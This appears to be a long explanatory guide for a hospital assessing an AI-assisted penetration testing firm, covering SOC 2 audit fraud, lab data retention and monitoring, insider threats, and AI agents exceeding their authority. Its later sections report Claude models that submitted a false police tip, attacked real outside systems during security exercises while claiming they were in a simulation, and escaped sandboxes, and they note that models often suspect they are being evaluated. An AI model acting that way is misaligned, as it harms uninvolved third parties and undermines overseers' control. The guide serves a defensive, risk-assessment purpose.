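Most sites with a TRUSTe seal were still fine, and the study compares sites without showing what effect the seal had on them. The study also predates AI security firms by many years. Large customers now often demand SOC 2, so good firms have strong reasons to get it too. Still, the hospital shouldn't treat several certification logos as a sign of quality, especially if the firm got them all quickly from one seller. ComplianceHub.Wiki suggests serious scrutiny if a supplier obtained SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a certification for US health privacy law together for under $15,000 in under 60 days.

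### Who checks the accountants?

Only a licensed accounting firm may sign a SOC 2 report, and American firms that do this work undergo peer review, normally every three years. An accountant from another firm examines the firm's quality controls, then reads the files from a sample of its audits, including SOC 2 work. The reviewer rates the firm as pass, pass with deficiencies or fail.

Peer review has some of the same weaknesses as the audits. The firm under review usually chooses its reviewer and pays the fee, though the body that runs the programme must approve the choice. The reviewer also sees only a few files, and a copied report can look respectable until someone compares it with another.

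The AICPA, which sets the rules for SOC 2 reports, addressed this last problem in May 2026, when it warned reviewers that checking one SOC 2 audit is often not enough, the Journal of Accountancy reported. Reviewers should ask which outside platforms an audit firm uses and whether it finishes its audits suspiciously fast. If they see signs of elevated risk, they may select several audits, often about five, led by different partners, and compare the reports with each other and with those from previous years. If they find identical risk assessments or test procedures, they will probably conclude that the work breaks professional standards. The firm could then get a worse rating and have to let an outsider review its completed audits.

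From 1 June the AICPA also planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews at firms that do SOC 2 work, early enough to influence which audits they select. It has continued a programme in which an expert rechecks a reviewer's conclusion about a particular audit. Comparing five reports side by side would very likely have exposed copying on the scale DeepDelver describes, so the AICPA's remedy is sensible, although reviewers still have to carry it out.

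A new audit firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after it joins the programme. A firm that signed 30 reports a month could issue 540 before that review was due. Later reviews can be up to three years apart. A new firm may be excellent, particularly if its partners did this work elsewhere for years, but the hospital can't use peer review to confirm that until the first review has taken place.

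### Reading the report

The hospital can start by looking up the auditor's licence, which takes a few minutes. It can do this through the accounting board of the US state where the auditor is based, or in CPAverify, a free national database. It should then ask for the auditor's latest peer review report, including any deficiencies, because the AICPA publishes only some of these reports online. If the auditor is too new to have one, the hospital can ask when the first review is due and who trained the people doing the audits.

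It is also worth asking the auditor directly whether it issued the report, using contact details from the state board, not the report itself. DeepDelver found that one leaked draft report had one audit firm's cover but still contained another firm's licence number, a mismatch a client could have caught with one search.

The next thing to read is the opinion, the auditor's overall verdict. An unqualified opinion is a clean one. A qualified opinion means the controls were acceptable except in some respect, which the auditor must describe. An adverse opinion means the controls failed in important ways, and a disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to decide. Clean opinions are common, so the hospital should read further even if the opinion is clean.

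A Type II report lists the firm's controls, how the auditor tested each one, and the result. For the firm's rule on closing a departing tester's accounts, the auditor may have written only "Inquired of management and confirmed that accounts are closed promptly. No exceptions noted." This means the auditor asked management whether the firm follows its rule, and management said yes. The auditor could instead have compared the closing dates of eight accounts with the staff records and found that one had stayed open for nine days after the tester left.

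The second result is an exception, a case in which the control didn't work as described, and it is much more informative. The hospital can ask why the account stayed open, whether anyone used it and what the firm has changed. Firms often reply to exceptions in a final section of the report, but the auditor doesn't normally test these replies. One account closed late wouldn't be a reason to reject the firm, but several would be if the testers who held them could still read about clients' unfixed flaws.

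Some problems are visible from the report alone. According to DeepDelver, Delve's Type II reports listed cyber insurance as a control, but the test result next to it was about security incidents. In one report, the company claimed in its description that the audit covered five areas, including confidentiality and privacy, but the auditor's tests covered only general security. The hospital can compare the company's description with the auditor's tests in any report. If the firm says that the auditor examined confidentiality, the report should include tests of it.

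The hospital can't tell from one report whether the auditor copied it. But it probably has SOC 2 reports from other suppliers on file, and it can compare any that come from the same auditor. Such reports normally share standard phrases, but the same sample sizes, test results and missing words at two unrelated companies would suggest copying.

The report also describes what the auditor left out. Firms usually rely on other companies for part of their service, and the auditor can either include those companies' controls or carve them out. Carving them out is common and legitimate. In the hospital's case, the firm may have carved out its cloud storage company and the lab whose model it uses. The report would then contain no test of how either protects the hospital's data, so the hospital would need separate reports on them. It should also look in the firm's report for controls that monitor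 those companies, such as a yearly review of their audit reports.

The other passage lists the controls the firm leaves to its customers. For example, the firm may publish its findings in an online portal and expect each client to tell it when an employee no longer needs access. If the hospital never does, a former employee could keep reading about its security flaws even though every control at the firm worked. The auditor's conclusions hold for the hospital only if someone there takes responsibility for each item on the list.

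### Is a SOC 2 report still worth having?

In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver hasn't verified the allegations against Delve but considers them specific enough to take seriously. Oliver writes that "we've turned SOC 2 into a checkbox exercise," and clients are partly to blame for that. DeepDelver recalls that quite a few large customers never looked at the company's report and only recorded that it had one. If clients treat all reports alike, a firm gains little by paying for a thorough audit.

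But the same account contains the best argument for reading the reports. Other customers asked for the penetration test report and the latest risk assessment behind the claims. DeepDelver's company had no penetration test and only a prefabricated risk assessment, and it lost several deals while it tried to do the work properly. This is one anonymous company's story, but in it the customers who asked for the documents were much harder to fool than those who accepted the badge.

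A detailed SOC 2 report is still useful because it gives the hospital dozens of specific claims to check, far more than a logo does, and because the accountant who signs it puts their licence at risk. The hospital can reasonably rely on the report as long as it doesn't treat the clean opinion as conclusive.

The hospital can't assign the auditor at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did, but it can copy their repeat measurements on a small scale. It can pick two or three controls that matter most for its own data and ask the firm for evidence of them, without revealing its choices beforehand. If the firm claims to encrypt every tester's laptop, the hospital can name a tester and ask to see that laptop's settings on a video call. A firm that has done what it claims will probably find this a minor nuisance.

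Checking an audit report takes time, and Mondaq sensibly advises matching the effort to the supplier's risk. A hospital could skim the report of a company that only runs its staff newsletter, but it should read the report of its security testing firm in full. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that a company that relies on a flawed certification may be the one held liable.

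## Who sees the client's data, and who monitors how the model is used?

The 40-person firm's fourth and last claim is that it monitors all model use. The lab also monitors this use for its own reasons, and may keep the prompts in which testers describe the hospital's weaknesses to do so. The hospital therefore needs to know who can read about its weaknesses and who would notice if someone misused the model.

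### One flaw, from prompt to report

Suppose a tester logs in to the patient portal as one patient, changes a number in the web address and sees another patient's blood test results. The hospital needs three weeks to fix this. Until then, anyone who reads a description of the flaw could exploit it.

The tester pastes the web address and the portal's reply into Claude and asks which other pages might have the same problem. Claude's answer goes into the tester's notes, a senior colleague checks the finding, and the firm sends the hospital a report. By then there may be copies in all of these places:

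| Where the flaw is on record | Who can read it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The tester's laptop and notes | The tester and the firm's administrators | Until the firm deletes them |
| The safety records of the lab or its cloud platform | Automated systems, and sometimes approved reviewers | Often 30 days, longer if flagged |
| The firm's report files | Senior testers, managers, perhaps a subcontractor | Often years |
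| The hospital's copy | Its security staff and whoever repairs the portal | The hospital decides |

The firm's files are probably a bigger risk than the lab's copy, because they last longer and the report lists all the flaws in one document with the hospital's name on the cover. The hospital should ask when the firm deletes its copies, including those in backups.

Some features of the model create further copies of the client's data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, files uploaded to its file service stay there until someone deletes them or they expire, and data from the containers in which Claude runs code can stay for up to 30 days. Transcripts of sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, can remain in an organisation's compliance records for six years by default, though a firm that knows about the setting can shorten that period.

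A tester can also leak a finding by asking the lab for technical help. If the model wrongly refuses a request, for example, the tester may want to send the lab the whole exchange. OpenAI tells Daybreak users not to send its support staff exploit targets or confidential third-party data unless it specifically asks for them through an approved route.

In this example the prompt also contains a real patient's blood results. Anthropic offers a version of its service for data protected by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, but it doesn't include Claude Code. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock need to check Amazon's terms instead. The hospital can avoid most of this problem by creating two fictional patients for the test. The tester can then prove the flaw by opening one fictional patient's results from the other's account.

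### Why labs want to keep prompts

A lab that deletes every prompt as soon as the model has answered can only check each request on its own. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. The whole series is plainly an attack, even though each attempt may look like a mistake or a harmless question.

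Attackers can also split their work across conversations. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A penetration tester asks the same questions in the same order, so the hospital should assume that its test could trigger a flag even if everyone behaves properly, and that the flagged prompts may be the ones that describe its worst flaws.

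The hospital has good reason to want nobody to hold such a list, because a thief who broke into the lab's records could find the unfixed flaws of many organisations at once. But the hospital also benefits from the lab's monitoring. If criminals stole the firm's login and used its relaxed safeguards to attack hospitals, the lab might be the first to notice. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse has involved stolen customer credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

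Retaining data for thirty days is a modest risk if the hospital fixes serious flaws within that time, because the record of a repaired flaw is of little use to a thief. The risk is greater for flaws in equipment that the hospital can't update for a year. The firm can reduce the risk by keeping the hospital's name out of prompts, but this works less well when an AI agent connects to the portal itself, because the portal's address and pages then appear in the conversation.

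### What Anthropic keeps and who may read it

Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days. By default, none of its staff can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, for example when an automated system flags possible harm, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Eligible customers can get audit logs of this access. The hospital can ask the firm whether it has these logs and whether it will report any entry that involves the hospital's data.

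Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. It may keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years. This applies even to customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic otherwise doesn't keep them after the model responds. A firm that tells the hospital that everything is deleted after 30 days has left out the exception for flagged data.

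A firm needs to be in Anthropic's verification programme to carry out an AI-assisted break-in. Anthropic requires data retention for the programme and, by default, human review of automated safety flags. However, an organisation that already has a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos may use the programme with zero data retention, but only for internal use. The portal test is external use, so if the firm promises to run it with relaxed safeguards and zero data retention, the hospital should ask to see Anthropic's written agreement to that.

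Firms that reach Claude through a cloud platform sometimes say that the data never leaves the platform. For Mythos-class models on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, the retained data normally stays with Amazon or Google. But to use the verification programme on Google's platform, a firm must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review that the programme requires, so Anthropic has limited the programme there to organisations with a retention exemption, until they can use the new system described next.

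### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in September for customers who can't accept retention by the lab. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported that it had reached public beta by late November. With all its options on, it works like this:

1. Prompts and answers go into cloud storage that Anthropic's customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.
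2. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for patterns across sessions and accounts, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or signs of a stolen login.
3. If they find one, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains neither prompts nor responses.
4. The customer's security team collects the alert, looks up the original conversations in its own storage and decides what happened.

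In a managed service, Anthropic's customer is the security firm, so "customer-controlled" storage means storage that the firm controls. The hospital would have one fewer company to worry about, but it would depend more on the firm, which would hold a searchable archive of conversations about its clients' security flaws and decide who could read it.

The alerts go to the firm as well. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer, here the security firm, now has to provide staff to review them. A bank can give this job to a team independent of the people it monitors. In a 40-person firm, the person who reads the alerts may work closely with the tester who caused them, or may be that tester. The hospital should ask who handles an alert about the head of testing.

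A firm can also truthfully say that it uses EFS even if it uses only part of it. Anthropic lets customers choose separately whether to store the data themselves, hold the encryption keys, and switch to fully automated review. If a firm has chosen only to hold the keys, Anthropic's reviewers could still see flagged prompts.

Anthropic's programme rules make self-storage depend on EFS becoming generally available and don't state whether it will cover work for clients. Its general retention rules still contain the two-year exception for flagged material. A firm that offers the hospital EFS should therefore show that Anthropic has accepted this service for EFS and that the exception doesn't apply.

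### OpenAI's rules and Private Safety Processing

OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to prevent harm. Some features store responses separately so that an application can retrieve them later. Zero data retention requires OpenAI's approval, which is separate from Daybreak approval. OpenAI may therefore still keep a firm's prompts under the normal rules even if the firm has Daybreak Red, the tier for penetration testing.

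A project that uses GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention must also have Private Safety Processing set up. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a design similar to Anthropic's. The prompts stay on infrastructure that OpenAI's customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related conversations. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act against the account.

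If the system wrongly flags the portal test as a real attack and OpenAI suspends the firm's access, the firm may appeal by showing OpenAI what it was doing. That could mean handing over the prompts that describe the hospital's security flaws. The hospital should settle in advance whether the firm may do this without asking.

OpenAI also has two arrangements for cases in which it decides that a customer can't use a particular model with zero data retention. Their names are easy to misread, so the hospital should compare what each one allows:

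| Arrangement | Who stores prompts | Can the lab's staff read flagged prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard for Mythos-class models | Anthropic or the cloud platform | Yes, approved reviewers can |
| Anthropic, EFS with every option on | The firm | No |
| OpenAI, standard | OpenAI | OpenAI doesn't rule it out |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The firm | No, unless the firm shares them |
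| OpenAI, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI, encrypted | No, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged prompts | Yes |

Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them. OpenAI keeps these for manual review under all its arrangements.

A firm that advertises "Private Safety Processing" could mean either of two settings in the table. OpenAI stores the hospital's data under only one of them, so the hospital should ask the firm for the setting's full name and see it on a shared screen.

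### What the lab's monitoring can't detect

A lab can compare activity across many sessions and accounts, so it can detect things that neither the firm nor the hospital is likely to see. Pogorelec describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic documented in September, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Each organisation would have seen only the part of the operation aimed at it.

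But the lab doesn't know what the hospital agreed to. It can't see whether anyone signed an authorisation, whether the signature was genuine or whether the test dates have passed. If a tester finished testing the hospital's portal and then used the same commands on a clinic, the prompts might look just as legitimate. The tester could also tell the model that the clinic had given permission.

The lab also can't see work the testers do by hand or with another company's model. It monitors for abuse and doesn't check the quality of the work. A mistaken report from Claude that the portal is safe wouldn't look like misuse. Neither lab promises to tell a security firm's clients when it flags the firm's activity.

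### What the firm can monitor

The firm knows which client each job is for, so it can check its staff's requests to the model against the authorised scope. It can also notice when a tester opens the hospital's files after the job has ended. If it uses EFS, it can feed the Safety Cases into the software it already uses to collect security alerts.

The firm can monitor only the accounts and machines it controls. If a freelancer pastes a finding into a personal chatbot on a home computer, that won't appear in the firm's logs. The firm can make this less likely by issuing laptops that block other AI services. OpenAI accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a freelancer would normally have to connect through the firm's network to use it, and the firm could then record the connection. This restriction doesn't stop the freelancer from using other models.

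The firm also has a reason to overlook problems, because it could lose the client by reporting a tester's mistake. The hospital can ask the firm to describe the last alert it investigated, with names removed, including what set it off, who looked into it, how long that took and what changed afterwards. A year of monitoring all model use will almost certainly produce a few false alarms, so a firm that claims to have done this but has never had an alert may be collecting logs that nobody reads.

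### What the hospital can monitor

The hospital can monitor what the testers do on its network. If the firm tells it which internet addresses the testers will use, the hospital's network records should show when they connected, which systems they reached and roughly how much data they took. The hospital can also place a decoy outside the authorised scope, such as a fake payroll folder that no tester has reason to open, and set an alarm on it.

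These records don't depend on the firm's honesty, but they show only what happens on the hospital's network. The hospital can't see the prompts, and it can't tell from a connection whether a person or a model chose the command. It also can't see what happens to a finding after the tester copies it.

If the firm's testers connected to the payroll server at two in the morning, the lab would probably see an ordinary penetration test, and the firm might see a tester working late. The hospital would see the connection and know that payroll was off limits, but it would need the firm's log to find out why the testers connected.

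### A log the hospital can use

Many firms will promise "full logging" without stating what they log. A list of logins wouldn't help the hospital explain the connection to the payroll server, while a complete transcript would be yet another copy of its flaws, and Anthropic's rules for managed services wouldn't let the client see the raw output anyway. A useful log records enough to reconstruct who did what, and refers to each finding by number. An entry for the flaw in the portal might look like this invented example:

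| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| User | J. Ortiz, signed in with a personal work login |
| Account | The firm's workspace for client work, with its identifier |
| Model version | Claude Mythos 5.2, Red Team Access on |
| Time | 14 April 2027, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Target | The portal's test server, by address |
| Action | Requested a second fictional patient's results; finding 17 |
| Approver | M. Chen, under version 2 of the hospital's authorisation |
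| Lab's request ID | The code that identifies this request in the lab's systems |

The user recorded in each log entry should be a named person. If five testers share a login, the log doesn't show which of them did what. When an agent does the work, the entry should include both the agent and the person who started it.

The time needs a time zone, because a firm in London and a hospital in Chicago could otherwise match the wrong events. The request ID is useful if the firm has to ask the lab about an event. OpenAI asks for it, along with the organisation, the project, the model and the time, when users report a problem.

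An agent can send thousands of requests in an hour, too many for anyone to review properly before approving each one. The firm can log every request automatically and have a person approve the plan, then separately approve any action that could change data or interrupt a service. If the log shows that M. Chen approved 900 actions in ten minutes, the hospital can conclude that Chen wasn't reading them.

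The firm must also be unable to change the log later. It can send each entry immediately to storage that doesn't allow changes, under an account that the testers can't administer. It can also calculate a fingerprint for each entry, a short code derived from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint and all later ones change. The firm could email the hospital the latest fingerprint each evening, so that if anyone later changed that day's log, its fingerprint would no longer match the emailed one.

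This protects the entries from later editing, but it doesn't stop a tester from recording a false entry or leaving one out. The hospital can check for this by picking a few connections from its own network records and asking the firm to find them in the log. It should do this in the first week, when the firm can still fix a gap. The contract has to include the right to see the log, because a firm may be less helpful after something has gone wrong.

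### Which models does the firm really use?

All of these arrangements depend on the firm using the model it has named. A firm could show the hospital its approved account for Mythos and then do most of the work with a cheaper model. It might have a good reason, since sorting routine scan results doesn't require the most capable model. But for each additional model it uses, the firm may be sending the hospital's data to another company with different rules.

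The firm may not know which model answered a request. OpenAI sometimes routes a request to a fallback model when its safety systems detect a risk of cyber abuse. With some models, such as GPT-6.1 Terra, a program that doesn't explicitly request Daybreak gets the standard safeguards, even if the firm has approval. The log should record the model that produced the answer and the access setting for that request, not just the model the firm meant to use.

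Many of the cheaper models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. If the firm runs one on its own servers, no lab receives the prompts. This may be the most private arrangement the hospital can get, but it also means no lab monitors the firm for misuse. If the firm rents the model from a hosting company, that company receives the prompts, and the hospital needs to know how long it keeps them and in which country.

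A Chinese model may run on a server in Ohio, so the nationality of a model's developer doesn't show where the data goes. The hospital has to ask the firm which models it uses, because the firm's nationality and partner logos don't reveal them.

Testers also write a lot of code, so a firm could use Claude for the test and a coding tool built on another model to write the exploit, and forget to mention the coding tool. The hospital should therefore ask about tools as well as models. For each one that will receive its data, it can request the name and version of the model, the company that runs it, what the testers use it for and how long anyone keeps the prompts. It should also ask the firm to report changes before they take effect.

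Checking the answer is harder. The firm's usage records with the lab are better evidence than asking the model for its name, which proves little because whoever sets up a model can instruct it to give any name. If the firm says it used Mythos for most of the work in the second week of April, its account should show heavy use that week, and the request IDs in its log should match. An account with almost no activity would suggest that the firm used another model or that its testers did the work themselves.

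## Will the firm's staff, suppliers and AI agents stay within their authority?

A good log lets the hospital find out afterwards why somebody connected to its payroll server at two in the morning, but the hospital would rather prevent unauthorised connections. Whether the 40-person firm stays within its authority depends on its suppliers, its employees and, increasingly, its AI agents, models that choose and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. All three have exceeded their authority in recent cases, sometimes at organisations with much bigger security budgets than the firm's.

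### A contractor and a restricted model

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a few people in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview without permission, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the evidence also included screenshots and a live demonstration, and one forum member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

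Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning systems that a supplier runs. It said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the supplier or affected Anthropic's own systems.

These accounts date from late April and are incomplete. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, which Anthropic's statement didn't address. The group's motives are also unclear. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, it described itself as curious, while SiliconANGLE reported that it avoided attacks so it wouldn't be detected, and both could be true.

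In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, says that thousands of people at the approved organisations probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". His number is a guess, but his reasoning also applies to a small firm, because each contractor with a login is one more person whom neither the lab nor the client has met.

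The hospital should therefore ask who besides the firm's employees can sign in to the workspace for its test, and which company employs each of them. If the firm answers "nobody", it can show the hospital the list of users.

### The way in through business software

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, through flaws in its suppliers' sales and administration software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Washington Post.

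Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to information from its IT, sales and personnel systems. It said nobody had reached its source code, its models or users' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had blocked Cathedral the same day, and that Cathedral had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security.

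The two companies also disagree about whether Cathedral was allowed to do this. According to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), Anthropic says Cathedral broke the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and Cathedral says it followed the standards of security research. Public accounts don't settle this. A hospital and its testers can avoid this kind of dispute by agreeing the rules in writing first.

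A testing firm uses the same kinds of business software as Anthropic. Its sales system may record which hospital is worried about which server, and its testers may discuss unfixed flaws in a chat tool that a dozen other applications can read. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, told the Post that connecting outside applications to company systems is already an enormous problem for everyone.

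Clients of a consultancy have already lost material in this way. In October 2025 the software company Red Hat confirmed that an intruder had copied data from a system its consultants used for client projects. The attackers claimed to have taken about 800 of the consultants' reports on clients' systems. Red Hat didn't confirm that number at the time, but it said the system held material such as project specifications and sample code, which clients could not have protected by securing their own networks.

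The hospital can ask the firm which outside services will hold the hospital's name, findings or passwords, and which of these it could do without. A testing firm needs somewhere to write its report, but it doesn't need to discuss the findings in its general chat tool or attach the scope of the test to the hospital's record in its sales system. The hospital can also ask when the firm last reviewed the applications connected to its email and files and removed some. If nobody has done this for two years, the firm probably has connections it has forgotten about.

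### Staff who worked for the other side

Angelo Martino worked for an American incident response company, which helps organisations deal with cyberattacks. He negotiated on clients' behalf with ransomware gangs, which lock an organisation's files and demand payment. In April 2023 he began selling clients' secrets to one of these gangs, BlackCat, according to the US Department of Justice's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty*. The secrets included the clients' negotiating positions and insurance policy limits, so the gang could estimate how much they would pay. Martino did this to five clients without their knowledge or his employer's.

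He also helped carry out attacks. His partners, according to CyberScoop, were Ryan Goldberg, an incident response manager at the security company Sygnia, and Kevin Martin, a negotiator at DigitalMint. The three agreed to give BlackCat's administrators 20 percent of any ransom in return for using its software. They attacked five American companies, according to Security Affairs' *Two US cybersecurity experts sentenced in ransomware case, third awaits July ruling*, but only a medical device maker paid. Its ransom of about $1.2 million would have left each man roughly $320,000 before laundering costs.

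The attackers' targets included a doctor's office in California, and they caused a leak of patient data from a doctor's office, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. Goldberg and Martin were each sentenced to four years in prison in April 2026, and Martino was sentenced to 70 months in July.

DigitalMint denied any misconduct, dismissed the two employees and cooperated with investigators, Security Affairs reported. Prosecutors also count Martino's employer among those he harmed. When talking to a security firm, a client should take seriously the possibility that its managers are honest about their staff but mistaken.

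The three men abused the same kind of trust that the hospital is about to place in its testers. Three criminals are too few to show that such abuse is common among security professionals, and the Justice Department doesn't mention AI in its accounts of the case. But a dishonest tester with a frontier model could do more damage alone, because the model can do work for which Martino needed partners.

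### What a background check would have caught

The Justice Department didn't state in its announcements whether the employers checked the three men's backgrounds, or whether any of them had a criminal record. An ordinary check covers identity, past jobs, qualifications and convictions, so it could have caught someone who had lied about a degree or served time for fraud.

But a check at hiring can find only what somebody has already recorded. If Martino's employer checked him when he joined, it couldn't have found his deal, because he hadn't made it yet. Martin, by contrast, was hired after the conspiracy had begun, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. A search of court records in 2023 would still have found nothing about it, because he didn't plead guilty until December 2025.

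Anthropic's requirement of background checks for Red Team Access is therefore sensible but limited. The hospital can ask what the checks cover, whether they include countries where a tester used to live, whether freelancers go through them, and how often the firm repeats them. A list of names, types of check and dates is enough, and leaving out the results protects the testers' privacy.

The hospital can do more by limiting what each person learns. Martino could sell the insurance limits because he had them. A penetration tester has no use for the hospital's insurance policy or its plans for paying a ransom, so the hospital should keep both off any shared drive the testers can open. It can also put a different fake login in each tester's copy of the briefing. If somebody later tries one of these logins, the hospital will know whose copy leaked.

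A useful rule inside the firm is that nobody can do the most damaging things alone. For example, a tester might need a colleague's approval to download the complete report after the job has ended. A dishonest tester would then need the colleague to collude or a good excuse to give them, even if the two are friends.

The firm should also name the testers in advance and tell the hospital before it replaces one. Otherwise, people the hospital hasn't approved may end up working on its network.

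### When agents went too far

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One was a page the Philadelphia police use to collect tips on unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in the form as if it might have information about a case and submitted it.

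The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. The police were angrier about the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, which they called "unacceptable", according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). By the published dates, the delay was closer to three months. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the model submitted the form.

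Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour. Claude had also exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that was meant to require a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government. Anthropic called the real-world effect minimal, notified the agencies and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

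None of these models was doing a penetration test. Four more serious incidents, which Anthropic assessed in September, are closer to what the hospital is buying. In each, a Claude model was doing a security exercise that required it to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access, and it broke into real outsiders' systems. The instructions in all four exercises also didn't state which systems were in scope.

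Claude Opus 4.7, for example, came across a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real but attacked it anyway, assuming it must be part of the exercise. When Anthropic later reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This is good evidence that an agent's instructions should state the scope.

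It isn't enough for every model, though. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Throughout, it maintained that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged that it might do harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous.

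Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that their targets were simulated. It now thinks it gave those statements too much weight. It attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The British government's AI Security Institute had similar trouble with Mythos 5. In 9 of the institute's 43 test runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is.

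Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but a penetration tester does tell it to, with permission. The models in the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth ran without cyber filters. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked those incidents, but a firm with Red Team Access has approval to work with some filters relaxed. The hospital therefore can't assume that the lab's filters would stop an agent that left its network.

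The models in the four incidents, however, worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run with no person stepping in. A tester who watches the agent and knows the hospital's systems would be much more likely to notice that it had attacked the wrong company. Anthropic also believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if its exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

### Why the version matters

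Newer models have done better on tests of this behaviour. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a different test, in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off test environment). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent.

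A firm that says it uses "Mythos" could mean either version. Products that partners began building on Mythos 5 in August may still run on it. The hospital should ask for the exact version and name it in the authorisation.

Even a 3.1 percent rate can make misuse likely over a long test. If an agent came across 30 such opportunities and had the same independent chance of misusing each one, the chance that it would misuse at least one would be 1 − 0.969^30, or about 61 percent. This isn't a forecast, because a real job may offer far fewer opportunities than a sandbox that Anthropic weakened on purpose. But a firm can't treat the newest model as a substitute for supervision.

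The model may also behave better in tests because it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This makes the low figure weaker evidence about real work, though it doesn't prove that the model would act differently on a hospital's network. Anthropic itself says that such suspicion makes real behaviour harder to predict.

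### Several agents on one job

Firms often split a large test among several agents, with one looking for weak points, another trying to exploit them and a third writing up the results. These agents may not catch each other's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that, on software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less than a single agent did and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else.

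Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having the coordinating agent publish a safety specification. Letting the agents discuss the work in a group chat or criticise each other didn't reliably help.

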